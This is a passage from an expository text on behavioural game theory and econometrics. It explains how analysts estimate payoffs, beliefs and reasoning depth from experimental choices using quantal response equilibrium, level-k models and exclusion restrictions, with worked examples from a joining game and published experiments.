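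With x = 10.9 and λ = 0.5, the joining game has three QREs, in which about 7%, 73% and 79% of people join. The usual way of choosing among them, following the solution up from λ = 0, leads to the one with 7%. An analyst who followed that rule with λ = 0.5 could not reproduce 73% with any x, because values below 12 lead to fewer than half the group joining and values above 12 lead to at least 93%. The calculation above avoids this problem by taking B directly from the data.

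### Using observed play as the belief

In two-step estimation, economists first count how often people took each action. They then treat those frequencies as everyone's beliefs about what others will do, and estimate the payoffs. This saves a great deal of computing because they don't have to solve for an equilibrium.

The method is valid when players' beliefs are correct, as equilibrium models assume. The data must also come from people who faced the same pattern of play. If everyone joins in half the groups and nobody joins in the rest, pooling the groups gives an estimated belief of 0.5, which no player held. The analyst also needs enough observations of each game to measure choice frequencies well.

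When people play a game repeatedly, it is more plausible that their beliefs are correct. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) adapted four behavioural equilibrium models to infer the payoffs of people who played the same game many times. A rival method, which looks for payoffs that would leave a player with little regret, avoided large errors but was exactly right less often. Noti estimated only one unknown payoff and left the problems of several unknowns and multiple equilibria to later work.

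For level-k players, the shortcut is wrong even with unlimited data. It would give an x of 10.9 instead of 16 for the level-1 players described above. An analyst could try plugging in only the observed play of lower-level people, but would first have to know who they were. Chui and colleagues judged this too complex and estimated the average level instead.

They did compare the two approaches for a version of QRE in which some people are level 0. The estimated values were nearly the same. For a good worth 40, observed play gave 39.0 and the full likelihood gave 39.2. But the estimated share of level-0 players was between 45% and 55% with observed play, depending on the value of the good, and between 80% and 88% with the full likelihood. In these games, then, the value could be estimated accurately without an accurate account of people's reasoning, and it would be a mistake to treat either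 share as a fact about the participants.

### Estimating types when the payoffs are known

Most of what researchers know about individual reasoning comes from experiments in which they took the payoffs as known. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), Stahl and Wilson started with a short list of player types and estimated which one best fitted each person's choices, allowing for errors. They found many level-1 and level-2 players. Their *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995) tested five types with limited rationality and a sixth with accurate expectations, using games with three actions per player.

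The later list of types included a "worldly" type, who responds to a mixture of noisy level-1 players and equilibrium players. When this type was included, the estimated share of level-2 players fell almost to zero. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games*, suspect that including the worldly type was the mistake. With three actions, different types often make the same choice, so the type that fits the data best can depend on which others are on the list.

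Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed their 16 guessing games so that players of different types would make different guesses. Each player had a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. A player earned more the closer their guess was to their own target times their partner's guess. The limits and targets varied from game to game and usually differed between the two players.

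In one game, a player with limits of 100 and 500 and a target of 0.7 faced a partner with limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 0.5. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess 500 on average, so guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to guess 0.5 × 300 = 150, so guesses 0.7 × 150 = 105. A level-3 player expects a level-2 partner to guess 0.5 × 350 = 175, so guesses 0.7 × 175 = 122.5. The equilibrium guess is 100.

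Some types still make the same guess in this game. Someone who rules out the partner's dominated guesses, meaning those that earn less than some other guess whatever happens, and treats the rest as equally likely would also guess 122.5. But across the 16 games, any two types differed at least eight times, so a participant's list of guesses can identify their type. Of the 88 participants, 43 matched a type's exact guess in seven or more games. Nobody would do that by luck, because every game allowed at least 200 whole-number guesses. The 20 people classified as level 1 from their guesses made exactly the level-1 guess 68% of the time, and the 12 classified as level 2 made the level-2 guess 72% of the time.

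Assuming the payoffs were known was safer here than in most experiments. A player who thinks all of the partner's possible guesses are equally likely does best to guess the target times the midpoint of the partner's range, whether or not they dislike risk. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could therefore predict the guesses of levels 1 to 3 without measuring anyone's attitude to risk.

To classify the other 45 people, they estimated each participant separately. They assumed that a person following type k makes that type's exact guess with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a logit error. If n is the number of games in which the person missed the exact guess by more than 0.5, s_ig is the guess, and d_k is the logit density of errors, the likelihood is:

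$$L_{ik}=(1-\varepsilon)^{16-n}\,\varepsilon^{\,n}\prod_{g\,\in\,\text{misses}} d_k(s_{ig};\lambda)$$

The best estimate of ε is n/16, and the person's type is the one with the highest likelihood. An exact match counts for far more than a near miss.

This procedure gives everyone a type, even people who may have followed none. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore compared each person's best-fitting type with the actual guesses of the other 87 participants, treating each participant's guesses as a rival type. If 12 or more of these rivals fitted the person better, they attributed the original match to chance. They also looked for clusters of people who resembled one another more than any of the types, which would suggest a missing type. They found only five small clusters, with 11 people in total. The table shows the number of participants of each type. In its last column, people in the clusters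 and those whose guesses looked random are left unclassified.

| Type | At least seven exact guesses | Best-fitting type | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 27 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Rules out dominated guesses once | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Responds to how people really played | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 30 |

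More than a third of the best-fitting level-1 labels did not survive. Level 1 seems to have served partly as a home for people whom no type described well. (Records of which information people looked up changed a few more classifications, which gives the total of 33 unclassified people mentioned earlier.)

People rarely played equilibrium, even though they could find it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained another 148 people to follow one of the types while playing against a computer. A large majority could work out the right guesses for any type, including equilibrium, though the experimenters had dismissed people who failed a comprehension test.

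The data also bear on whether people expect others to make mistakes. In Stahl and Wilson's version of the model, level-2 players respond to noisy level-1 players, so in these games they would guess between the usual level-1 and level-2 guesses. Only one of the 88 participants did so in ten or more games. This conflicts with findings by Zhu and colleagues and by Wright and Leyton-Brown that people treat others as much noisier than themselves. Guessing games may encourage people to follow a formula and assume their partner does too. However, the data can't distinguish level-k from the cognitive hierarchy, because with the commonly suggested average level of 1.5, hierarchy players at levels 2 and 3 both make the ordinary level-2 guess.

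Only 34 of the 88 participants showed a detectable link between the size of their errors and how much those errors reduced their payoffs. Sixteen guesses per person is too few to detect a weak effect, but Costa-Gomes and Crawford concluded that many of the mistakes came from faulty reasoning rather than lack of effort. A logit estimate of payoffs assumes that people make a mistake less often when it reduces their payoff more. If people's mistakes don't follow that pattern, the estimate can be wrong even when the analyst has identified everyone's reasoning level correctly.

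### People who change their way of reasoning

The eight people who seemed to follow equilibrium departed from it 44 times out of 72 in the games where equilibrium and level 3 called for different guesses, always in the direction of level 3. People at levels 2 and 3 also strayed more often when one player's target was above 1 and the other's was below it. These departures suggest that assigning each person a single fixed type is too simple.

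Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, reanalysed the same guesses with a model in which one person can use several rules. Each person belongs to a type, and each type has its own probabilities of using the various rules. If π_r is the share of people of type r, and Λ_r(k) is how often that type uses rule k, the log-likelihood is:

$$\log L=\sum_i\log\left[\sum_r \pi_r\prod_g\sum_k \Lambda_r(k)\,P_k(a_{ig})\right]$$

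This becomes the fixed-level formula if every type uses just one rule, and the formula for redrawn levels if there is only one type. An analyst can therefore estimate how consistent people are instead of assuming it.

A single game can't show whether each person sticks to one rule or switches between rules. Suppose half of all guesses in a game are level-1 guesses and half are equilibrium guesses. Half the people might always use the level-1 rule and the other half the equilibrium rule, or everyone might choose between the two at random with equal probability. A second game would distinguish these cases, since only people who choose at random would switch rules, but two games are still not enough if there are two types of people and both mix rules.

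In an example from Kline, observing two games per person isn't enough to distinguish two populations. In the first, 16% of people use equilibrium 65% of the time and the rest use it 40% of the time. In the second, 30% use it 30% of the time and the rest use it 50% of the time. In either population, the chance that a randomly chosen person uses equilibrium is 44% in a single game and 20.2% in both of two games. Kline proved that, with R types, observing each person in 2R − 1 games is enough if the rules make sufficiently distinct predictions in those games.

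The rules in Kline's model included level 1, level 2, equilibrium and two looser rules, in which a person picks at random from either all the guesses within their limits or all the undominated ones. Two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity both favoured five types, which requires nine suitable games. Each row of the table shows how often one type used each rule.

| Share of people | Level 1 | Level 2 | Equilibrium | Any undominated guess | Any guess |
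|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 10% | 4% | 7% | 31% | 49% |
| 20% | 70% | 0% | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| 15% | 19% | 42% | 4% | 24% | 11% |
| 15% | 6% | 4% | 45% | 40% | 4% |
| 6% | 8% | 90% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

These estimates agree with the counts of exact guesses. Someone of the third type, who uses level 2 in 42% of games, has about a 54% chance of making at least seven exact level-2 guesses in 16 games. Adding 54% of the third type to all of the last type, who almost always use level 2, gives about 14% of participants. Costa-Gomes and Crawford counted 12 out of 88, which is also about 14%. Their clear level-2 players were probably a mixture of these two types.

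The largest type is harder to interpret because picking any guess within the limits is the same as choosing at random, so calling it a mode of reasoning rather than noise adds little. Kline also assumes that people switch rules independently of the game, and warns that learning or differences in difficulty could look like switching. Difficulty probably explains some of the apparent switching, given how often people strayed when one target was above 1 and the other below.

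Kline, like Costa-Gomes and Crawford, took the payoffs as known. An unexpected move by a level-1 player is harder to interpret when the analyst must also estimate the payoffs. The move may be an error, which would suggest a small difference in payoffs, or the player may have reasoned differently that time, in which case it could be the best response to another belief and suggest a large difference.

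## What choice data alone cannot settle

More data often helps an analyst tell a mistake from a considered choice. But if two explanations predict the same choices in every situation the analyst has seen, more observations of the same situations can't distinguish them. Economists call an unknown quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Payoffs, beliefs, reasoning depth and noise can all be unidentified when choices are the only data.

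### Weak preferences or noisy choices

Without a payment of known size, logit choices can't separate λ from the strength of people's preferences, and other noise formulas have the same problem. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, write the probability of choosing action 1 over action 2 as

$$P(1)=F\left(\frac{U_1-U_2}{\mu}\right)$$

where U is an action's expected payoff, μ is the size of the player's errors (1/λ in the logit case) and F is an increasing function. If both the payoffs and μ are ten times larger, the probability stays the same.

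In the joining game, 73% of players join when the safe payment is 6, so λ(Bx − 6) = 1. Suppose the experimenter privately offers some players a safe payment of 8 instead, and 50% of them join. Their partners don't know about the offer, so these players have no reason to change B. The 50% joining rate means that λ(Bx − 8) = 0. The analyst can now measure the noise because the safe payment rose by a known amount. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2λ = 1, so λ = 0.5 and Bx = 8.

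Bx = 8 is the safer of these two results. Under any rule by which people choose better actions more often, an even split means that the two actions have the same expected payoff. The estimate of λ also depends on the logit formula being right and on the noise staying the same when the stakes change. Goeree and colleagues doubt that the noise stays the same. They point out that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but would be common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which people's choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

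One alternative makes the odds depend on the ratio of the expected payoffs instead of the difference:

$$P(1)=\frac{U_1^{1/\mu}}{U_1^{1/\mu}+U_2^{1/\mu}}$$

The ratio rule with 1/μ = 3.5 also fits the 73% and the 50%. If every payoff doubled and beliefs stayed the same, logit would predict that 88% of players join, but the ratio rule would still predict 73%. An analyst applying an estimate of λ at much higher stakes therefore needs some data from those stakes.

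### What people want or what they expect

Knowing that Bx = 8 still leaves B and x unknown. The same difficulty arises in any game with two players and two actions each. Let α be what a player gains by joining, compared with staying out, if the other player stays out. Let α + β be the gain if the other joins. The expected gain is then

$$(1-B)\,\alpha+B\,(\alpha+\beta)=\alpha+\beta B$$

Under logit, the log-odds of the observed choices equal λ times this gain:

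$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\lambda\alpha+\lambda\beta B$$

For another noise formula, the analyst instead applies the inverse of F to the left-hand side. Either way, the transformed choice probability equals one payoff term plus another multiplied by the belief. In the joining game, α = −6 and β = x. A known payment can fix λ and α, but halving the belief B and doubling β leaves the right-hand side unchanged.

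Observing the player in more situations doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the player's own payoffs stay the same across ten situations but the partner's circumstances differ. The analyst then has ten equations but twelve unknowns, which are the ten beliefs and the two payoff terms. Each new situation adds one equation and one more unknown belief, so the analyst still has too few equations.

The data do rule some values out. B is a probability and can't exceed 1, so x must be at least 8. If the analyst also assumes that the player gives the partner at least a 50% chance of joining, x is at most 16. The three values that fitted the 73% under different models of reasoning (16, 13.5 and 10.9) all lie in this range. The range is narrow enough for some predictions but not for others. If the partner were certain to join and λ were 0.5, at least 62% of players would join when the safe payment was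 7, but the share could be anywhere from 12% to 88% when it was 12.

To narrow the range, the analyst must either measure beliefs directly or use an exclusion restriction, a change that can affect a player's beliefs but not that player's own payoffs. Assuming equilibrium also fixes B, but the estimate of x then depends on that assumption being correct.

### Errors that can explain anything

So far, the analyst has assumed a particular formula for noise. The usual version of QRE adds a random error, averaging zero, to each action's expected payoff, and the player picks the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula.

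Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that QRE rules out nothing in a single game if the analyst doesn't assume that errors are independent and identically distributed across actions. In any game with finitely many players and actions, if people choose each action at least some of the time, some distribution of errors makes their behaviour a QRE. This holds even if the errors must be independent, as long as their distributions can differ across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, as long as they can be correlated.

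Goeree and colleagues show how easy it is to choose error distributions that make people usually pick the worse option. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2, and only the worse one has an error. The error is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. The worse option's value plus its error is then 3 with probability 0.9, so people choose it 90% of the time.

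The same trick works in the joining game. Suppose that x = 1, so that a successful joint venture is worth much less than the safe 6. With correct beliefs, B = 0.73 and joining has an expected payoff of 0.73. Let the error on joining be +6 with probability 0.73 and about −16.2 with probability 0.27. This error also averages zero, and 73% of players join, as observed. A suitable error could produce the same behaviour for any other x. Haile and colleagues conclude that, with errors this flexible, behaviour in one game contains no information about unknown payoffs.

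Haile and colleagues objected to the habit of treating a close fit in one game as evidence for QRE, often after estimating a new λ for each version of an experiment. They did not mean to attack QRE itself. Logit QRE does restrict behaviour, but how much depends on the game. In one game with three actions per player, it predicts that people almost never choose one of the actions unless noise is very high. It allows almost any split between the other two, provided that the Nash equilibrium action is at least as common as the other. Haile and colleagues suggest simulating the full range of outcomes that a model could produce in a game before drawing conclusions from its fit.

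Goeree and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft of the theorem, proposed restricting the choices instead of the errors. Their regular QRE requires four things:

- Every action has some chance of being the player's choice.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, makes the player choose it more often.
- The player chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

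The last condition excludes both rigged examples. Together the conditions can be quite restrictive, even without a formula for the noise. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with a matching pennies game. The row player earns 9 if the players choose Up and Left, 1 if they choose Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. The column player loses 1 in the first two cases and gains 1 otherwise. Up is better for the row player if the chance of Left is above 1/6, and Left is better for the column player if the chance of Up is below 1/2. If both players choose their better action more often, the chance of Left must be between 1/6 and 1/2 and the chance of Up must be at least 1/2, which leaves one sixth of all possible combinations of these chances.

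An analyst can infer much less from regularity when payoffs are unknown. If 73% of players join, regularity implies that Bx is above 6 and, if their beliefs are correct, that x is above 8.2, but it sets no upper limit on either.

The fourth condition can also fail for errors that are not obviously contrived. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and people judge the second and third almost perfectly but the first very badly, with normally distributed errors of variance 10. Goeree and colleagues say people would choose the first option about half the time. The correct figure is closer to a quarter, but their point stands, because people would hardly ever choose the second option even though it is worth twice as much as the first. This could happen when one option is an unfamiliar product, though Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

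Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, let the errors take almost any form but assume that their distribution stays the same from game to game. Choices then have to respond sensibly when payoffs change. If U and P are the expected payoffs and choice probabilities in one game, and U′ and P′ are those in another, QRE requires that

$$\sum_a \left[U'(a)-U(a)\right]\left[P'(a)-P(a)\right]\ \ge\ 0$$

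On balance, choices must move towards the actions whose expected payoffs have risen. Similar inequalities apply to any cycle of three or more games, and together they are called cyclic monotonicity. In the joining game, raising the safe payment by 2 increased the share choosing it by 0.23, so the sum is 2 × 0.23 = 0.46 and the data satisfy the two-game inequality.

Melo and colleagues tested the inequalities on 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played up to four card-matching games with three actions each, for 10 or 20 rounds per game, with a new random partner every round. On the pooled data, the test rejected QRE at the 5% level, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All of the violations came from the row players, the only ones whose own payoffs differed between games. When Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, the test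 rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96.

They took the contrast between the pooled and individual results as a sign that people differ. That is probably true, but the individual results are weak support for QRE. The average student violated 42% of the inequalities, and someone who ignored the payoffs would violate roughly half. With so few rounds per game, the test could not reject QRE for many people who responded poorly to payoffs. Differences in precision alone also cannot explain the pooled failure. If everyone plays the same games with the same expected payoffs, and each person satisfies the inequalities, their average does too. In this experiment, however, only one of the three sessions included all four games, so some comparisons were between different groups' choices.

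The test also needs known payoffs, so it can reject a model of noise but can't recover what people want. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that choices across a suitable series of games can identify both the utility function and the distribution of errors if players are in a QRE. They strongly rejected logit in their own matching pennies data.

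### One step from 50 or two steps from 75

In the guessing game with a fraction of two-thirds, somebody who expects level-0 players to average e and reasons k steps from there guesses

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k} e$$

A guess of 33 could be one step of reasoning from 50 or two steps from 75. Most analysts avoid the ambiguity by assuming that everyone starts from 50.

Ballester, Vorsatz and Ponti (2023), in *Uncovering seeds*, estimated people's starting points, which they call seeds, from their guesses. They allowed seeds to differ between people but assumed that they have the same distribution at every level above 0. Under that assumption, the level-1 guesses have the same distribution as the seeds, squeezed into the range from 0 to 67, and the level-2 guesses have the same distribution squeezed into the range from 0 to 44. They then used a computer to search for the seed distribution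 and the share of people at each level that best fit the data.

Ballester and colleagues applied the method to guesses from readers of three newspapers, the *Financial Times*, *Spektrum* and *Expansión*. It classified fewer players as level-1 than as level-2, because it attributed many guesses of 33 to two steps of reasoning from a starting point between 70 and 80. They explain that this is partly mechanical. Level-2 guesses are packed into a smaller range, so if starting points of 50 and 75 are equally common, a level-2 player is 1.5 times as likely as a level-1 player to guess 33. The method replaces an assumption about where people start with an assumption about how starting points relate to depth, and this changes how a very common guess is classified.

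The estimated seeds are more believable when something in the game explains them. In another game, whose description included the number 80, about half of the players above level 0 had a seed of 80. Ballester and colleagues also analysed 1,146 guesses pooled from six versions of the guessing game with different fractions. The seeds clustered at 100, 50, 40 and 80, and their method classified 38% of guesses as level 1 and 55% as level 0. A level-1 player with a seed of 100 guesses 67 when the fraction is two-thirds, but so does someone who multiplies the largest allowed number by the fraction without thinking about the other players.

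Changing the fraction can separate depth from starting point if people keep both the same across games. With a fraction of one half, a player who takes one step from 50 guesses 25, and a player who takes two steps from 75 guesses about 19. Many guesses in Nagel's experiment and in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's still fit a start from the midpoint when the games changed. So the conventional starting point has better support in guessing games than the newspaper estimates suggest. Games with named actions or an obvious focal point could easily be different.

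In the joining game, the estimated payoff can depend more on the starting point than on the depth of reasoning. The table shows the x that fits Bx = 8 and λ = 0.5 under two assumptions about how often level-0 players join.

| Level-0 players join | x if everyone is level 1 | x if everyone is level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 16 | 13.5 |
| 80% of the time | 10 | 10.5 |

If level-0 players join 80% of the time, an analyst who gets everyone's level wrong will still be close to the right x. Wrongly assuming that level-0 players join half the time causes a larger error, even if the analyst gets the levels right. The estimate of x is then 16 instead of 10, or 13.5 instead of 10.5.

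### Averages of people who differ

Analysts usually pool the choices of many people, because each person makes too few to study alone. In *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, Golman (2011) showed that even if every individual follows the logit formula exactly, when people differ in precision their average behaviour doesn't fit the formula for any λ. With four or more actions, no set of independent and identically distributed errors can reproduce this average behaviour.

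Suppose half of the players in the joining game have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.9, so the average is 0.5. The next table shows what happens when the expected advantage of joining over the safe payment is 2, and when it is 10.

| Advantage of joining | Share joining, λ = 0.1 | Share joining, λ = 0.9 | Share joining overall | λ estimated from the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 86% | 70% | 0.43 |
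| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 87% | 0.19 |

The same people appear less than half as precise when the advantage is larger. The careful players then make almost no mistakes, so nearly all the mistakes come from the careless ones. This also distorts estimates of payoffs. An analyst who applied λ = 0.43 from the first row to the 87% in the second would estimate the advantage of joining at 4.3, when it is 10.

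In a companion paper, *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (2011), Golman proved that with two actions the pooled λ is always below the true average unless everyone is equally precise. The pooled λ approaches the average as the payoff difference shrinks, and the lowest individual λ as the difference grows. In 8,013 simulations, which allowed more than two actions, the pooled λ was below the average 93% of the time and was typically 85% of the average. Studies that report a single λ have therefore probably made people look more careless than they are.

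One choice frequency isn't enough to identify the mixture of λs in a population, either. Golman uses a game from an experiment by Guyer and Rapoport in which one action always pays 1 more than the other, and 90% of people chose it. A single λ of 2.2 fits this result. A population in which half the people never make a mistake and the other half have a λ of 1.4 fits equally well, as do countless other mixtures.

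Allowing λ to vary between people, as Rogers and colleagues did, solves much of the problem if the data cover a wide enough range of payoff differences to show how λ is distributed. Golman recommends relying on the conditions of regular QRE, because a group satisfies each of them whenever all its members do. The estimate of Bx = 8 in the joining game still holds for this reason. When joining and the safe payment have the same expected payoff, careful and careless players both split evenly between them. The estimate of λ = 0.5 depends on everyone having the same λ, since a mixed group would give a different value at another payoff difference. If players also differ in B or x, an even split shows only the safe payment at which the group as a whole is divided, and some members may value success far more than others.

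## Designing games that separate preferences from beliefs

Choices in the joining game show that Bx is 8. To separate the belief B from the value x, the analyst needs an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that can change a player's beliefs but not their own payoffs. Economists who study firms have to look for such a variable in their data. Xie, for example, studied KFC and McDonald's using the distance from each market to a chain's nearest distribution centre, which affects that chain's costs but not its rival's. An experimenter can create such a variable by changing what the other player earns.

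### Changing only the partner's payoffs

Suppose the experimenter lowers the partner's safe payment and tells both players. The player's own payments stay the same. But the partner now has less reason to stay out, and a player who realises this will raise B. If the share of players who join rises from 73% to 82%, the log-odds rise from 1 to 1.5. With λ = 0.5, this means 0.5(Bx − 6) = 1.5, so Bx has risen from 8 to 9.

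Since x has not changed, the whole increase comes from the belief, B. If B rose by 0.1, then 0.1x = 1, so x = 10 and B went from 0.8 to 0.9. If B rose by 0.08, then x = 12.5 and B went from 0.64 to 0.72. Because B can't exceed 1, the new data also raise the minimum possible x from 8 to 9. If B was initially at least 0.5, x is at most 16, and B must have risen by between 0.06 and 0.11.

Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, worked out what this kind of design can reveal when the analyst knows neither the players' beliefs nor how much they value money. Each version of the game, or treatment, gives the partner different payoffs. Let S_t be the log-odds of joining in treatment t, and B_t the average belief. (Differences between people's beliefs count as part of the noise.) With logit errors, the equation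 from the previous section becomes:

$$S_t=\lambda\alpha+\lambda\beta B_t$$

The player's own payoffs are the same in every treatment, so α and β are too. Subtracting the equation for treatment 1 removes α:

$$S_t-S_1=\lambda\beta\,(B_t-B_1)$$

Dividing the result for treatment 3 by the result for treatment 2 removes λ and β:

$$\frac{S_3-S_1}{S_2-S_1}=\frac{B_3-B_1}{B_2-B_1}$$

The left-hand side uses only observed choices, and the right-hand side contains only beliefs. Suppose the experimenter raises the partner's safe payment above its original level in a third treatment, and 62% of players join. The log-odds in the three treatments are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so the ratio is −0.5/0.5 = −1. The belief therefore fell by as much in the third treatment as it rose in the second, whatever the value of x.

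### Checking beliefs against what partners do

Correct beliefs must change in the same proportions as the partners' behaviour. Suppose partners joined 80% of the time in the first treatment, 90% in the second and 70in the third. The changes from the first treatment are then +10 and −10 percentage points, so their ratio is also −1, which is consistent with correct beliefs. If partners had instead joined only 55% of the time in the third treatment, the ratio would be −2.5, and the players' beliefs must have been wrong in at least one treatment.

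Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Players who always underestimate the partner's chance of joining by 20 percentage points would still pass, because their beliefs would change by the right amounts. Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated a player with this bias in another game, and its choices passed a similar test. Players whose beliefs always move half as far as they should would also pass.

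The analyst needs two more facts to get from ratios to actual values. Let D be the change in belief between the first two treatments, B₂ − B₁, and let R_t be the ratio of belief changes for treatment t. Then:

$$B_t=B_1+D\,R_t \qquad \lambda\beta=\frac{S_2-S_1}{D} \qquad \lambda\alpha=S_1-\frac{B_1}{D}\,(S_2-S_1)$$

The estimates now depend on B₁ and D. To find these, the analyst could assume that beliefs are correct in two of the treatments, or ask players what they expect. With B₁ = 0.8 and D = 0.1, the formulas give λβ = 5 and λα = −3. Since λ = 0.5, x is 10 and α is −6, which matches the safe payment. If the analyst had instead assumed beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7, x would still be 10, but α would be −4, wrongly implying that the player values the safe payment of 6 at only 4. An analyst who knows both λ and the value of the safe payment needs only one belief. For example, B₁ = 0.8 gives x =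 8/0.8 = 10.

Aguirregabiria and Xie also derived a check that needs only two treatments and the assumption that people prefer more money to less. In the joining game, the safe 6 is better than the 0 from joining alone, so α must be negative. The last formula then requires B₁/D to be greater than 2. If partners' joining had risen from 15% to 25%, the players' beliefs could not have been correct in both treatments, because B₁/D would have been only 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.

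All of this assumes that players don't care what their partners earn. Someone who feels sorry for a partner with a lower safe payment might join to help, and the analyst would mistake this sympathy for a rise in B.

### Players who do not react

The level-1 player who joined 73% of the time had x = 16 and B = 0.5. This player expects the partner to choose at random, with equal odds, whatever the partner earns, so still joins 73% of the time when the partner's safe payment falls. S₂ − S₁ is then zero, and the formulas divide by zero. More treatments of this kind don't help. The analyst can see that the player's belief isn't changing, but can't tell whether it is fixed at 0.5 with x = 16 or at 0.8 with x = 10.

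The level-2 player who joined 73% of the time, with x = 13.5, does react when the partner's safe payment falls from 6 to 5. This player thinks a level-1 partner is then more likely to join, so B rises from 0.59 to 0.71 and the player joins 85% of the time. The design can therefore separate these two explanations of the original 73%, even though it can't measure x for the level-1 player.

Groups are harder to interpret when some players never change their beliefs and others predict their partners correctly. If half the players are of each kind, the average belief moves only half as far as the partners' behaviour. An analyst who assumes everyone's beliefs are correct will then estimate β at about half its true size.

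The published version of *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2021) gives conditions under which an analyst can recover each person's utility and beliefs separately. This avoids averaging over people who react and people who don't, but it requires many choices from each person and still fails for anyone whose beliefs never change.

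### Two experiments with fixed payoffs

Aguirregabiria and Xie first applied their method to a matching pennies experiment that Goeree and Holt published in 2001, with 50 students at the University of Virginia. Half were row players, who wanted a match, and half were column players. Column players earned 80 cents for a mismatch and 40 cents for a match. The only payment that changed was the row player's prize when both chose their first action.

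| Row player's prize | Row players choosing the first action | Column players choosing the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 52% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 84% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 20% |

The column players' own payoffs were the same in all three games, so in the model any change in their choices comes from a change in what they expected row players to do. Their payoffs were also symmetric. Their second action earned 40 cents more than their first if the row player chose the first action, and 40 cents less otherwise. This leaves one unknown payoff instead of two, so two games are enough to test beliefs, and an analyst who knows the column players' belief in one game can work out their beliefs in the others. Suppose they were right about the 320-cent game, in which 96% of row players chose the first action. With logit errors, their choices in the 44-cent game then imply that they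 expected 12% of row players to choose the first action, compared with the 8% who did.

None of the tests rejected the hypothesis that beliefs were correct, and every p-value was above 0.5. But with only 25 people in each role, the tests could easily have missed moderate errors in beliefs.

The row players' own payoffs did change, so the same method doesn't work for them. The 96% who chose the action that could pay 320 cents may have valued 320 cents very highly, or they may have thought the column player was quite likely to let them win it. Aguirregabiria and Xie could not separate the two explanations.

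Aguirregabiria and Xie's second application used the Frankfurt data of Heinemann and colleagues, whose participants chose between a safe amount and a risky option that paid €15 if enough others also chose it. Everyone in a group faced the same safe amount, so no treatment changed one person's payments alone. But the group size and the share of people who had to take the risk for it to succeed also varied. Aguirregabiria and Xie used these two variables as the exclusion restriction because they affect the chance of success without changing what success or failure pays. B is now the probability a participant assigns to enough others taking the risk.

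The data came from 146 participants in groups of four, seven or ten. The next table shows the estimates for groups of seven with a safe amount of €3.

| Share of the others who had to join | Estimated belief that enough would join | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 56% | almost 100% |
| Two thirds | 36% | 77% |
| All | 27% | 7% |

Participants knew which tasks were harder, but they treated the tasks as much more alike than they were. Heinemann and colleagues' own estimates show a similar pattern, except that most people were too optimistic about the two-thirds task. Aguirregabiria and Xie found the same optimism in groups of seven for safe amounts from €7.50 to €10.50, but too much pessimism at lower amounts.

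Aguirregabiria and Xie repeated their tests of correct beliefs with three different error distributions. All three tests rejected correct beliefs at the 5% level when the safe amount was €3, but none did when it was €12 or €13.50. Few people joined when the safe amount was high, whatever the task, so there was little variation from which to infer beliefs. These tests do not support the paper's conclusion that beliefs were also biased at high safe amounts.

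The estimates also suggest that participants liked risk when amounts were small and disliked it when they were large. A curve such as u^α, with one α for all amounts, can't describe both. But the estimates depend on the treatments in which Aguirregabiria and Xie assumed that beliefs were correct. For most safe amounts, they chose the three treatments where their test came least close to rejecting that assumption. At €13.50, this gave a lower utility than a smaller amount had, which they took as a sign that beliefs in the chosen treatments were wrong. Beliefs could also have been wrong at other amounts, where the estimates looked reasonable.

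### Private side payments

The calculations so far assume a known distribution of errors. Aguirregabiria and Xie propose measuring it with a random side payment, z, which a player receives for choosing one of the actions, whatever the other player does. Each player sees only their own z. If F is the distribution of errors, the probability of joining is:

$$P(z)=F(z+\alpha+\beta B)$$

The analyst looks for the side payment, z*, at which half of the players join. If errors are equally likely to favour either action, an even split again means that the two actions have equal expected payoffs, so α + βB = −z*. In the joining game, z* is −2, which is equivalent to privately raising the safe payment from 6 to 8.

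Changing z from this point shows how people respond to advantages of known size. The share joining is F(1) at z* + 1, F(2) at z* + 2, and so on. If errors are logit with λ = 0.5, the shares at z* + 1, z* + 2 and z* + 4 are 62%, 73% and 88%. A different pattern would mean the logit formula or the value of λ is wrong.

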